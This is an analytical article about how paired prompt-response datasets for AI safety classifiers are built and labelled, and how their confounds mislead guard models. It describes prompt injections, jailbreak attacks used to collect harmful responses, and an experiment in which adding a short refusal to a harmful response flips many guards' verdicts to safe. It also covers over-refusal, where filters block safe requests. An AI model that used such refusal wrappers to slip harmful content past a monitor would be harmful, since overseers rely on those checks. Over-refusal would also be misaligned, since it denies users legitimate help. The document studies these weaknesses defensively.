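A more serious objection is that many of the "malicious" labels don't mean that a prompt is harmful. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 520 come from AdvBench, where the label does mean a harmful instruction. The other 2,658, or 84%, come from two collections of prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model depart from its operator's instructions. *How to Prevent Prompt Injections*, by deepset, the software company that built one of the collections, defines an injection as a prompt that tricks a model into writing something its providers clearly didn't intend. That can be hate speech, but it can also be a leaked system prompt. If a model obeys a prompt to ignore its instructions and write a poem about cheese, the injection has succeeded but the response is harmless.

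Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of label differ in meaning. They don't report the harmful rate for each source, but their totals give a lower bound on the share of safe responses to AdvBench's prompts, which are blunt requests for harm. The seven models gave about 3,640 responses to these prompts. Even if all 1,535 harmful responses in the corpus were among them, at least 57% would be safe. The real share is probably higher, since the injections are likely to have produced some harmful responses too. The injection labels therefore make the gap between prompt harm and response harm look larger, but the gap exists without them.

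The judge doesn't seem to have caused the mismatch between prompt and response labels either. Two people labelled 1,050 of the pairs, and their labels matched the prompt label 61% and 57% of the time, compared with 63% for the judge. These figures are higher than the corpus figure of 50.46% at least partly because harmful responses were much more common in this sample (163 of 1,050 by the judge's count), which makes higher agreement possible.

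### Which model answers

The harmful-response rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B, a fourfold difference on identical prompts. Model size didn't consistently predict the rate. The larger model had a lower rate in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of all seven models.

The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 got a harmful response from at least one model. On 159 of these, exactly one model failed, and on just 18, all seven did. On another 43, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did, perhaps because models in a family share training data and methods. Some of the 159 single-model failures may be false positives from the judge or due to chance in a single sample, so the true overlap could be somewhat larger.

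The prompt still matters a good deal. The seven models' failures fell on 509 prompts, but would have been spread over roughly 1,370 if the models had failed independently at their observed rates. Some prompts are riskier than others for most models, though very few cause every model to fail.

A classifier that reads only the prompt must give all seven responses to it the same score. Suppose a filter blocked, for every model, exactly the 509 prompts that make at least one model fail. It would stop all 1,535 harmful responses, but it would block about 3,560 prompt-response pairs in total, for a precision of 0.43. It could raise that precision only by letting some harmful responses through.

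Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompt-response pairs and tested each with and without the response. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.04 on this data. Four of the classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 on the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the response. Their precision at the chosen threshold rose from just under one half to about 0.6. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, rose from 0.05, close to guessing, to 0.885, the highest score. Training on complete pairs puts all five at a disadvantage in the test without responses, and a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. With only the first 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full score.

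From these results, the researchers argue that rejecting harmful-looking prompts deprives users of help they should have received. In this corpus, a filter that blocked every malicious prompt would stop about 14 safe responses for each harmful one. But the corpus doesn't label refusals, and a user loses little when a filter blocks a request the model would have declined anyway. How much users lose depends on how many of the safe responses were useful, which can't be determined from the corpus.

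### Measuring how severity changes

Binary labels also do not show how severity changes between prompt and response. A model can respond to a severe request with something milder, or add disturbing detail to a harmless remark. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a study by three Microsoft researchers, uses four severity levels: safe (0), low (1), medium (2) and high (3). Human annotators scored each prompt and response separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the highest of the four scores is the overall severity.

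Trained annotators wrote the 1,250 prompts to cover all the categories and levels. Each prompt went to one model, GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with no system prompt and with content filtering off. The counts below come from the published totals.

| | Safe response | Harmful, but milder than the prompt | Harmful, same severity | Harmful, more severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prompt | 364 | – | – | 32 | 396 |
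| Harmful prompt | 745 | 18 | 83 | 8 | 854 |

Severity fell from prompt to response in 763 exchanges (61%), stayed the same in 447 (36%) and rose in 40 (3.2%). Most of the unchanged exchanges (364) were safe prompts with safe responses. The 61% depends on how many harmful prompts the annotators wrote. Among harmful prompts alone, severity fell in 763 of 854 cases (89%).

Of the 40 escalations, 32 began with a safe prompt. In one, the user wrote one sentence identifying the thumbscrew as an early modern torture instrument. The model agreed and described how the device injured people, which raised the violence score from safe to medium. The other eight began with a harmful prompt, and the response scored higher. In the paper's example, a user mentioned an interest in bondage and listed some equipment, and GPT-5.1 gave detailed safety advice on each item. The annotators raised the sexual score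 from medium to high because of the detail.

Neither response helped anyone do something malicious, and many readers would call both appropriate. The severity scale measures how explicit or graphic the content is. That suits a content filter, for example on a service for children, but the scale doesn't measure whether a response complied with a malicious request.

The pattern also varied by category. When a prompt contained sexual content, 24.9% of the responses did too, compared with 11.3% for self-harm, 8.3% for violence and 7.3% for hate. Of the responses with violent content, 42% followed prompts that had none, compared with 19% for sexual content. The last two percentages are rough because they are based on 33 violent and 58 sexual responses.

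### Harmful prompts as a trigger for review

A company that can't afford to check every response might check only those that follow a harmful prompt. In the Microsoft data, that policy would send 854 responses to review. Of these, 109 were harmful (18 + 83 + 8), out of 141 harmful responses in total:

precision = 109 / 854 = 0.128

recall = 109 / 141 = 0.773

If the prompt label triggered review, reviewers would read 745 safe responses and still miss 32 harmful ones. Recall is fairly high largely because this policy reviews 68% of all responses. A random 68% would catch about 68% of the harmful ones, with a precision of 0.113, so the prompt label is only slightly better than chance as a trigger.

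The policy looks better when severity is considered. Of the 32 missed responses, 29 were low severity and 3 were medium. All seven high-severity responses followed harmful prompts, so a company worried mainly about the worst content would miss less of it than the recall suggests, though seven cases are too few to rely on.

The recall also depends on the study's artificial mix of prompts. If only 5% of prompts were harmful and the models behaved as they did in the study, recall would fall to about 8%, because most harmful responses would then come from the far more numerous safe prompts. Recall would probably be higher on real traffic, because the study's safe prompts came from annotators writing about hate, sex, violence and self-harm, and a request for a pasta recipe is much less likely to lead to a harmful response. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* makes no claim about how common harm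 is in ordinary use.

The two studies differ sharply on safe prompts.

| | Mishra and colleagues | *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a harmful label | 53% | 68% |
| Harmful responses after harmful prompts | about 6.7% | 12.8% |
| Harmful responses after safe prompts | about 0.25% | 8.1% |
| Share of harmful responses that followed a harmful prompt | about 97% | 77% |

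Most of this difference probably comes from the definitions. Unlike a label for explicit content, a label for compliance with malicious intent largely rules out drift (a harmful response to a harmless prompt). But under both definitions, the large majority of harmful prompts got safe responses.

### What a stored response is evidence of

The Microsoft prompts weren't matched across GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, so the main data can't show how much the model matters. To measure this, the researchers gave six models the same 600 public prompts from XSTest and a similar set called Do-Not-Answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 each gave harmful responses to 17.2% of harmful prompts, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also did so on 14.0% of safe prompts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4.1. Grok-4 matched DeepSeek-V3.1 on safe prompts but gave harmful responses to 27.0% of harmful ones. A GPT-5 grader labelled these responses, and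 on the human-labelled data only 23% of the responses it labelled harmful were harmful, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Models can also give unsafe responses at the same rate for different reasons. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) examines dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Some unsafe responses came from models that didn't recognise the risk, and others from models that recognised it but didn't keep to a safe answer. Models with similar rates of unsafe responses differed in how often each failure was the cause.

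The same model can produce harmful responses at very different rates in different settings. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, the lowest rate of the five Claude models compared. On the claude.ai website, where a system prompt includes safety instructions, the rate was 99.53%, almost as high as the best model's. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the responses flagged as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

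In a paired dataset, the label on a stored response can stay correct because the text doesn't change, but the frequency of harmful responses depends on the model that generated the responses and the conditions under which it ran. With the same prompts and judge, about 90 of Qwen 2.5 14B's responses in the seven-model corpus were labeled harmful, compared with about 370 of Gemma 3 27B's. Neither count is much help in predicting how an eighth model would respond.

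The model that writes the training responses also affects what a guard learns. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) lists poor calibration after a change of response model as a known weakness of guards, whose stated confidence then no longer matches how often they are right. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in finance, medicine and law, tested replacing the 7-billion-parameter model that had written its training responses with a 24-billion-parameter one, while keeping the proportions of safe and unsafe labels the same. The resulting guard did better on the paper's own specialised test and worse on public benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that older or smaller models wrote many of the responses in those benchmarks, in a style closer to the 7-billion-parameter model's. If so, a guard's score on a public benchmark depends partly on how closely its training responses resemble the writing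 of those older or smaller models.

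## How the responses in paired datasets are produced

A paired dataset needs both harmful and harmless responses, but the harmful ones are hard to collect from current models, which decline most harmful requests. Dataset builders therefore use older models or models without safety training, or explicitly instruct models to comply. As a result, one set of models often writes most of the harmful responses and another writes most of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on such a dataset can score well by learning to tell the models apart, without learning much about harm.

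### One weak model, sampled several times

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *BeaverTails* from more than 28,000 questions, most of them written by people trying to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. They kept the opening question of each conversation and added context where it was too short to make sense. In the smaller of their two releases, which has 30,207 prompt-response pairs, every response came from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model made by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples of following instructions. Three quarters of the prompts have three different responses, and the rest have six or more. The researchers raised the sampling temperature to 1.5 to get that much variety from one model.

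The larger release has 99,734 distinct pairs on 16,851 prompts. It is usually described as having 333,963 pairs, but that figure counts annotations, of which each pair received 3.34 on average. Rao and colleagues, who tested WildGuard on a sample of BeaverTails, describe a test split of 33,400 items, too many for the smaller release, and say Alpaca-7B generated those responses too. The responses in both releases therefore seem to come from one small model from 2023.

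Annotators labelled each exchange as a whole. They marked it safe only if it was "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories of harm, which ranged from self-harm to financial crime, meaning that the question and answer together neither encourage harm nor lead to it. Under this rule, a response that neutralises the risk in a harmful question makes the exchange safe. For example, if someone asks whether a certain poison would kill a neighbour's dog, a reply that suggests talking to the neighbour about the barking makes the exchange safe, while "Yes, that would work" makes it unsafe, although that reply is harmless by itself. In the notation used earlier, the label is y(p, r), and it can be 0 when y(p) is 1.

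Ji and colleagues wanted a filter that wouldn't turn away every user whose question sounded dangerous, and the rule serves that purpose. But it also lets very different texts be labelled safe, including refusals, good advice and answers too muddled to help anyone. BeaverTails contains muddled answers because a high temperature sometimes made Alpaca-7B produce garbled text. If annotators marked many of those answers safe, incoherence would itself be a clue to the label.

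In the larger release, 44.64% of the labels are safe and 55.36% unsafe. This near balance reflects Alpaca-7B's weak safety training. In *Safe RLHF*, a sibling project, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) chose the same model partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers to identical prompts. They trained it to be safer over three rounds, and in each round people labelled responses written by the model being trained. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model. A dataset built from the final model's responses to those prompts would therefore contain about a twentieth as many harmful responses as one of the same size built from Alpaca-7B's.

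When a single model writes every response, a classifier can't use authorship to predict the labels. But its only examples of harm are in Alpaca-7B's responses, which average 61 words.

### Three models with the same schooling

For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), an overlapping team at Peking University later collected 265,000 prompt-response pairs on 44,600 prompts, or about six responses per prompt. The responses came from Alpaca-7B and two newer models, which the team made by training Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on the same 52,000 Alpaca examples. A fourth model trained on those examples, with 70 billion parameters, wrote 63.6% of the prompts.

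The team avoided ready-made chat models because they wanted other researchers to be able to trace the models' behaviour back to open training data. They also kept the models small enough to train on one machine. Both choices make sense for a dataset meant for training experiments. But three models that learned to answer from the same examples probably write more alike than three models chosen at random, so the dataset has less variety than you would expect from three generators.

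For each prompt, a model wrote one response at its default settings and ten more at a higher temperature. The team then ranked the responses by similarity, removed garbled text and kept readable responses that differed from each other. They report 32% less garbled or unclear content than in BeaverTails. Selecting for difference also changes the mix of labels. Suppose a model gives nine refusals in nearly the same words and two harmful answers. If the selection keeps one refusal and both harmful answers, the harmful share rises from 18% to 67%. This is useful for training a classifier, which learns little from nine nearly identical refusals, but the labels don't show how often the models failed.

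People and AI systems labelled the pairs jointly, using 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Ji and colleagues then trained a moderation model on the data and compared it with existing tools. Their model was 93% accurate at telling safe exchanges from unsafe ones, against 88% for Llama-Guard2. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 5% of the unsafe exchanges, although 96% of those it flagged were unsafe. Much of that gap comes from different policies, because OpenAI's tool looked for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, while the dataset also covers fraud, privacy violations and environmental damage. The new model also had an advantage because its training data came from the same generators and followed the same labelling rule as the test data. Its five-point lead over Llama-Guard2 is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare on another model's responses.

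### Refusals from a second model

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) wanted the dataset in *AEGIS2.0* to be usable commercially, which ruled out text from OpenAI's models and from Alpaca, which was trained on their output. They took 12,168 responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1, a model without safety training. It complied with many harmful requests, leaving the dataset short of refusals, so they instructed a larger Google model, Gemma-2-27B, to decline 5,200 harmful prompts in various ways. Some of its responses refuse outright, while others offer different help, explain the consequences, teach something about the topic or steer towards a safer one.

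All 5,200 of Gemma's responses are labelled "safe", so every unsafe response in Aegis 2.0 comes from Mistral. Anyone who can recognise Gemma's writing therefore knows the label of 30% of the pairs without considering whether they are harmful. This is easy to miss because Ghosh and colleagues' limitations section still lists Mistral as the only source of responses.

The researchers labeled Mistral's responses in two steps. Annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and if they called it safe, the response got the same label. If they called it unsafe, a jury of three language models voted on the response, because the prompt might have been the only problem. To measure the effect of letting a harmful prompt decide the response's label, the researchers also trained a guard model on data that copied the conversation's label to the response. Its F1 score for response harm was just over 0.5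 on each of two outside tests, compared with more than 0.75 for guards trained on the jury's labels.

Ghosh and colleagues chose the jury's members and instructions by how well their verdicts matched WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. WildGuard was trained on labels from GPT-4, so a systematic error in GPT-4's judgement could pass through WildGuard and the jury into Aegis 2.0. If a guard model does well on both WildGuard's dataset and Aegis 2.0, the two results aren't fully independent evidence.

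Adding Gemma's refusals to the training data raised a guard's score on labelled responses to XSTest from 0.847 to 0.883, but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.757 on WildGuard's test set and from 0.876 to 0.866 on Aegis 2.0's own test set. These changes are small, and they don't clearly show that the refusals made the guard better at recognising harm.

### Asking the same models to refuse and to comply

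For WildGuardMix, Rao and colleagues wanted both a refusal and a compliant response to every prompt. They used eight models: GPT-3.5, four open chat models (OLMo, Vicuna, Llama 3 and Mistral) and three versions of Dolphin, a family tuned to refuse less. They gave the models each prompt with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. Harmless prompts needed the instruction too, because the models often refused requests that only sounded sensitive.

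Because a model doesn't always do what the instruction asks, GPT-4 labelled each item for prompt harm, response harm and refusal, and the researchers recategorised items that didn't match the intended labels. In a check of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 95% of refusal labels, 92% of prompt-harm labels and 82% of response-harm labels. Some of the response-harm disagreements are probably over hard cases, since the annotators of WildGuard's test set also agreed least about response harm.

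| Source of the pairs in the training set | Prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, stated directly | 6,062 | 12,124 |
| Harmless prompts, stated directly | 2,931 | 5,862 |
| Harmful prompts, disguised | 4,489 | 8,978 |
| Harmless prompts, written in the style of an attack | 4,339 | 8,678 |
| Additional hard cases | – | 2,334 |
| Total | – | 37,976 |

The hard cases came from studying an early classifier's mistakes. It had trouble mainly with responses that comply but include a warning or a caveat, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more of them, along with matching refusals. For harmful compliances, they went back to the eight models, because GPT-4 tended to detect the harm and refuse. As a result, GPT-4 wrote only responses meant to be harmless. The workaround was sensible, but it created a link between author and label in a small part of the dataset.

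In the main part of the dataset, each prompt appears once with a refusal and once with a compliance, so the prompt alone can't be used to predict whether the response is a refusal. Harmful and safe responses aren't balanced. If every compliance with a harmful prompt is harmful and all other responses are safe, the 35,642 prompt-response pairs contain 10,551 harmful responses and 25,091 safe ones. Refusals make up 17,821 of the safe responses, or 71%. The remaining 7,270 are helpful answers to harmless prompts, and without them, every safe response would be a refusal.

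Pairing responses by prompt doesn't ensure that the same model wrote both. A model with strong safety training will often refuse a harmful request even when instructed to comply, and that refusal can't be used as the compliant response. The Dolphin models therefore probably wrote a larger share of the harmful compliances than Llama 3 did, even though all eight models received both instructions.

### A response of every type

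Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built the dataset in *HarmMetric Eval* to test judges rather than train them. For each harmful prompt, they collected responses of the same fixed set of types to find out which kinds of harmless response a judge mistakes for harmful ones. They count a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, addresses the prompt and would actually help. Instructions for making a bomb out of water fail the last condition.

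| Type of response | Number per prompt | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direct | 2 | Asked models without safety training |
| Harmful, after an attack | 2 | Used known attacks on models with safety training |
| Refusal, prevention and redirection | 1 of each | Requested all three in a single query |
| Irrelevant | 3 | Reused harmful answers to unrelated prompts |
| Useless | 2 | Repeated the prompt, or agreed to help and stopped there |

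A prevention response argues against the user's goal or warns about its consequences, while a redirection suggests an ethical alternative. The dataset has more than 3,500 prompt-response pairs, including one reference answer per prompt for the scoring methods that need it. People reviewed all the harmful responses.

The score for each type is roughly the share of prompts on which a judge rates all four harmful responses above the harmless one. For irrelevant and useless responses, a tie counts as half. Scores from four of the judges show how much the result depends on the type.

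| Judge | Refusal | Redirection | Irrelevant | Empty agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.945 | 0.934 | 0.864 | 0.632 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.793 | 0.506 |
| ShieldGemma | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
| WildGuard | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.297 | 0.292 |

ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, would look perfect if the only safe responses were refusals and redirections. WildGuard's low score on refusals probably comes from missing harmful responses rather than from flagging refusals as harmful. A model fails a prompt if it misses any of the four harmful responses, and Yang and colleagues found that WildGuard often missed harmful content presented as a cautionary example.

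The irrelevant responses are a clever addition because they are harmful texts paired with the wrong question, so a judge can't dismiss them by recognising a cautious tone or a well-behaved author. But whether they count as harmless depends on the labelling rule. If someone asks about tax fraud and gets working instructions for a weapon, BeaverTails' rule would surely label the exchange unsafe, while HarmMetric Eval counts the response as harmless because it doesn't help with the fraud. Some of ShieldGemma's apparent errors are therefore disagreements about what counts as harmless.

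The refusals, preventions and redirections have a different problem. All three come from one query and so share an author, which means a judge may be able to separate them from the harmful responses by style alone. A result that Yang and colleagues call surprising supports this concern. Among the existing methods they tested, ROUGE-1 recall, which counts how many of the reference answer's words also appear in the response, had the best overall score, 0.823. The best existing judge that prompts a language model scored 0.750, although a judge that the researchers then fine-tuned did better than both. The reference answers are harmful responses, often from an uncensored model, so any response with similar vocabulary gets a high score and a short refusal gets a low one. ROUGE-1 recall can therefore pick up how this dataset's harmful responses were made without detecting harm.

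### What filtering leaves out

Most of these recipes discard some responses, which changes the population the dataset represents. Suppose a model answers 1,000 harmful prompts with 900 refusals, 60 harmful responses and 40 safe answers that don't refuse, so 6% of its responses are harmful. Removing the refusals, as SEA-SafeguardBench did, raises that share to 60%. The remaining labels are as correct as before, but the dataset no longer shows how often the model responds harmfully.

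Keeping only responses that match an intended label has a less obvious effect, because it also removes prompts. Let q(p) be the chance that a model's response to prompt p has the label the builder wants. If the builder makes k independent attempts and keeps the first success, the prompt stays in the dataset with probability

1 − (1 − q(p))^k

Suppose the builder wants refusals and keeps only the prompts that get one. The model refuses each of 500 easy prompts 95% of the time and each of 500 hard prompts 50% of the time. After one attempt per prompt, about 475 easy and 250 hard prompts remain, so the hard share drops from 50% to 34%. With up to four attempts per prompt, about 500 easy and 469 hard prompts remain, and the hard share is 48%.

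*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) measured this loss while teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The training used refusals that the model itself wrote when instructed to, and WildGuard checked whether each response was a refusal. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88% of the pool) had no accepted refusal. A standard pipeline would have dropped these prompts without notice, and the researchers point out that they may be the hardest examples. Up to four rounds of retries, with progressively stronger instructions, reduced this to 79 prompts (0.20%).

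Retries restore the prompts, but they add refusals that the model was unlikely to write. López-Ávila and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, attaching a general-purpose refusal to each failed prompt. This also keeps every prompt, but it repeats the same refusals across many of them, which makes their wording easier to memorise. The researchers don't claim that either method produces the better final model.

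Filtering with a judge also builds the judge's errors into the data. The dataset excludes refusals that WildGuard fails to recognise and includes compliances that it mistakes for refusals. If a researcher later uses WildGuard to measure refusals in a model trained on that data, as López-Ávila and colleagues do, the measurement may miss the same errors.

Selection can also happen at the testing stage. When Rao and colleagues tested guard models on the Safe RLHF data, they used only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, and sampled 1,000 of them. This prevents a guard from inferring the label from the prompt alone, but it excludes every prompt that the generating model answered consistently, with stored responses that were all safe or all unsafe.

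### When the author gives away the label

Suppose two models wrote the 1,000 responses in a dataset, half of them harmful and half safe. The older model wrote 450 of the harmful responses and 50 of the safe ones, and the newer model wrote the rest. A classifier learns to recognise the older model's writing and labels everything by that model harmful and everything else safe.

| | Harmful, A | Safe, A | Harmful, B | Safe, B | Accuracy of the author rule |
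|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided dataset | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% |
| Balanced dataset | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% |

On the lopsided dataset, the classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 responses correctly without having learned anything about harm, and it mislabels all 100 that break the pattern linking generator to label. On a dataset with 250 responses of each label from each generator, it does no better than guessing.

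Both datasets have 500 harmful and 500 safe responses, so checking that the labels are balanced overall wouldn't reveal the problem. A second classifier that judges harm, and is right 80% of the time whoever wrote the response, would score ten points below the author rule on the lopsided data and 30 points above it on the balanced data. A developer choosing between them on the lopsided test would wrongly pick the author rule, and training on the lopsided data would push a classifier toward that rule.

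For any number of generators, the best accuracy available from authorship alone is

accuracy = (1/N) × Σ max(h_g, s_g)

where h_g and s_g are the numbers of harmful and safe responses from generator g, and N is the total. This should be compared with the accuracy of giving every response the more common label, which needs no knowledge of the author. In BeaverTails the two are equal, because there is only one author. In Aegis 2.0 the answer depends on how many of Mistral's responses are harmful. If 60% were, the author rule would score 72%, against 58% for calling everything safe.

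| Dataset | Who wrote the harmful responses | Who wrote the safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-7B |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Three Alpaca models | The same three models |
| Aegis 2.0 | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Gemma-2-27B |
| WildGuardMix | Eight instructed models | The same eight models and GPT-4 |
| HarmMetric Eval | Models without safety training, and models under attack | One query for refusals, preventions and redirections; reused harmful answers for the irrelevant type |

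Using the same models for both labels doesn't guarantee balance, because models differ so much in how often they produce harmful responses. Based on the Safe RLHF figures, pooling 1,000 responses from Alpaca-7B with 1,000 from the final model on the same evaluation prompts would give a set in which about 96% of the harmful responses were Alpaca-7B's, even though the two models share a common origin. To get equal numbers of each label from each model, a builder has to sample the safer model far more heavily. The filtering effects described above then return, since the safer model's rare harmful responses may come from an unusual set of prompts.

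Some evidence also suggests that who wrote the stored responses matters when the data trains a chatbot rather than a classifier. López-Ávila and colleagues added helpful answers to their training data to limit over-refusal. When those answers came from an outside dataset, the trained model refused 15.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own answers to almost the same prompts, and WildGuard confirmed that they complied, the rate was 5.2%. Only the replacement answers had been checked, so authorship may explain only part of the ten-point difference.

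## When refusal wording stands in for safety

When the harmless responses in a dataset come mostly from models with safety training, refusal phrases appear almost entirely in responses labelled safe. A classifier trained on this dataset can learn to treat refusal as proof of safety. It would then label as safe a response that declines in one sentence and gives harmful help in the rest, which a careful annotator would label harmful. Training won't correct this mistake if the dataset contains no such responses.

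### Refusal labels in two training sets

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted the combinations of refusal and harm labels on responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and GR-Train. GR-Train is the training data for GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
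| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

No refusal in WildGuardMix has a harmful label, and only 114 of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train (0.58%) do. A classifier that labeled every refusal unharmful and everything else harmful would be right 89% of the time on WildGuardMix and 93% on GR-Train. Always giving the more common label would be right 61% of the time on WildGuardMix and 52% on GR-Train.

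These counts use refusal labels, though, not refusal phrases. Rao and colleagues recategorised responses that didn't match their intended labels, so a response that declined and then helped anyway may have been labelled as compliance. The count of zero could therefore partly reflect how annotators define a refusal, and some harmful responses may contain refusal wording.

### The same harmful content with a refusal added

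Feng and colleagues tested what nine guards had learned by adding a short refusal to each of the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's test set. They left the prompt and the original response text unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". They tried three refusals per response and recorded a failure if any of them changed the guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. Because any extra text can affect a classifier's verdict, they repeated the test with three neutral sentences as controls.

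| Guard | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal | Verdict changed by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
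| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

The percentages are shares of all the harmful responses, including those the guard had already missed. WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of them, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The refusals changed its verdict on an even larger share, 54.8%, of the harmful responses from Aegis 2.0's test set.

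A fragment that shared some words with the refusals but didn't refuse anything changed none of WildGuard's verdicts, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result.

A guard might label a response harmless because it has classified it as a refusal. Feng and colleagues could test this on the five of the nine guards that also output a refusal label. When an added refusal changed WildGuard's harm verdict, it also changed the refusal label from compliance to refusal 61.6% of the time. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was only 18.6%. In most of the remaining cases, the guard presumably still labelled the response as compliance but also as harmless, so the harm verdict doesn't simply follow from the refusal label.

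### What the comparison between guards can prove

Within a single guard, this is a controlled experiment because only the added sentence differs. Neutral sentences affect WildGuard much less than refusals do, so the refusals caused its changed verdicts. It's harder to show that the training data caused the weakness, because the evidence comes from comparing guards that differ in many other ways.

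The three guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train changed their verdicts 10 to 37 points more often after refusals than after neutral sentences. For the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it, the gap was at most 1.4 points. That fits the explanation, but five guards are too few to separate the effect of the labels from the effects of base model, training method and size. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard was more sensitive by 6 to 7.5 points on average, so size clearly matters. But it can't explain all of the differences, since GuardReasoner and Nemotron Safety Guard both have 8 billion parameters and their rates were 16.0% and 5.6%.

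Another difference is that WildGuard and both GuardReasoners predict refusal as well as harm, while neither Aegis-trained guard predicts refusal. Learning both labels together might lead a model to associate them, regardless of how often they coincide in the data. The remaining guards suggest that this isn't a full explanation either. Llama Guard 3 1B doesn't predict refusal, yet its rate was 18.1%, while both Qwen3Guards do and stayed below 9%.

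Aegis 2.0 is also not a clear example of training data without the confound. The refusals that Ghosh and colleagues added to it are all labelled safe, so refusal wording should predict the safe label there too. Feng and colleagues instead credit the variety of those added responses. This is plausible because if safe responses take many forms, stock refusal phrases identify fewer of them, and a guard benefits more from learning other cues. But no guard in the comparison isolates the effect of that variety. A cleaner experiment would train the same base model twice, on versions of a dataset that differ only in whether some of the harmful responses contain refusals.

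### Removing the shortcut and what it costs

Feng and colleagues also tried to repair seven of the guards, all but the two Aegis-trained ones, without retraining them. For most guards, they collected 300 examples in which a refusal had changed the verdict, along with 150 ordinary refusals and compliances. They then learned an on-off switch for each of the model's processing units (its attention heads and neurons). The units left on had to reproduce the guard's normal verdicts, and the units switched off had to reproduce the mistaken ones. Permanently removing the switched-off units, between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuard's test set. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the repair, the rate fell from 17.0% to 4.0%.

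After the repair, average F1 for response harm on WildGuard's test set was almost unchanged (75.3 to 75.0), but average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7% and precision fell for several guards. The published scores for Llama Guard 3 1B imply that its false alarms roughly doubled, from about 80 to about 170 of the 1,406 unharmful responses. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the guards being more likely to label any response "harmful", which would also lower the rate of changed verdicts. Repeating the neutral-sentence test on the repaired guards would help to separate this effect from any real improvement.

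The repair had other drawbacks. WildGuard missed 2.0% of genuine refusals before it and 6.9% after. GuardReasoner 1B still changed its verdict on 11.7% of harmful responses. The choice of units also matters. Switching off only neurons eliminated WildGuard's changed verdicts but cut its recall on harmful responses from 67.4% to 30.1%, which would make it useless as a filter.

### Preferred replies that aren't harmless

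A related confusion affects chatbot training data. Each conversation in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has two alternative replies and a record of which one a crowdworker preferred. For the "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then, without a definition of harm, marked the more harmful of the two. Training treats the other reply as the good example.

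In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred replies in that part. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworkers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong before a preferred reply could be assumed harmless.

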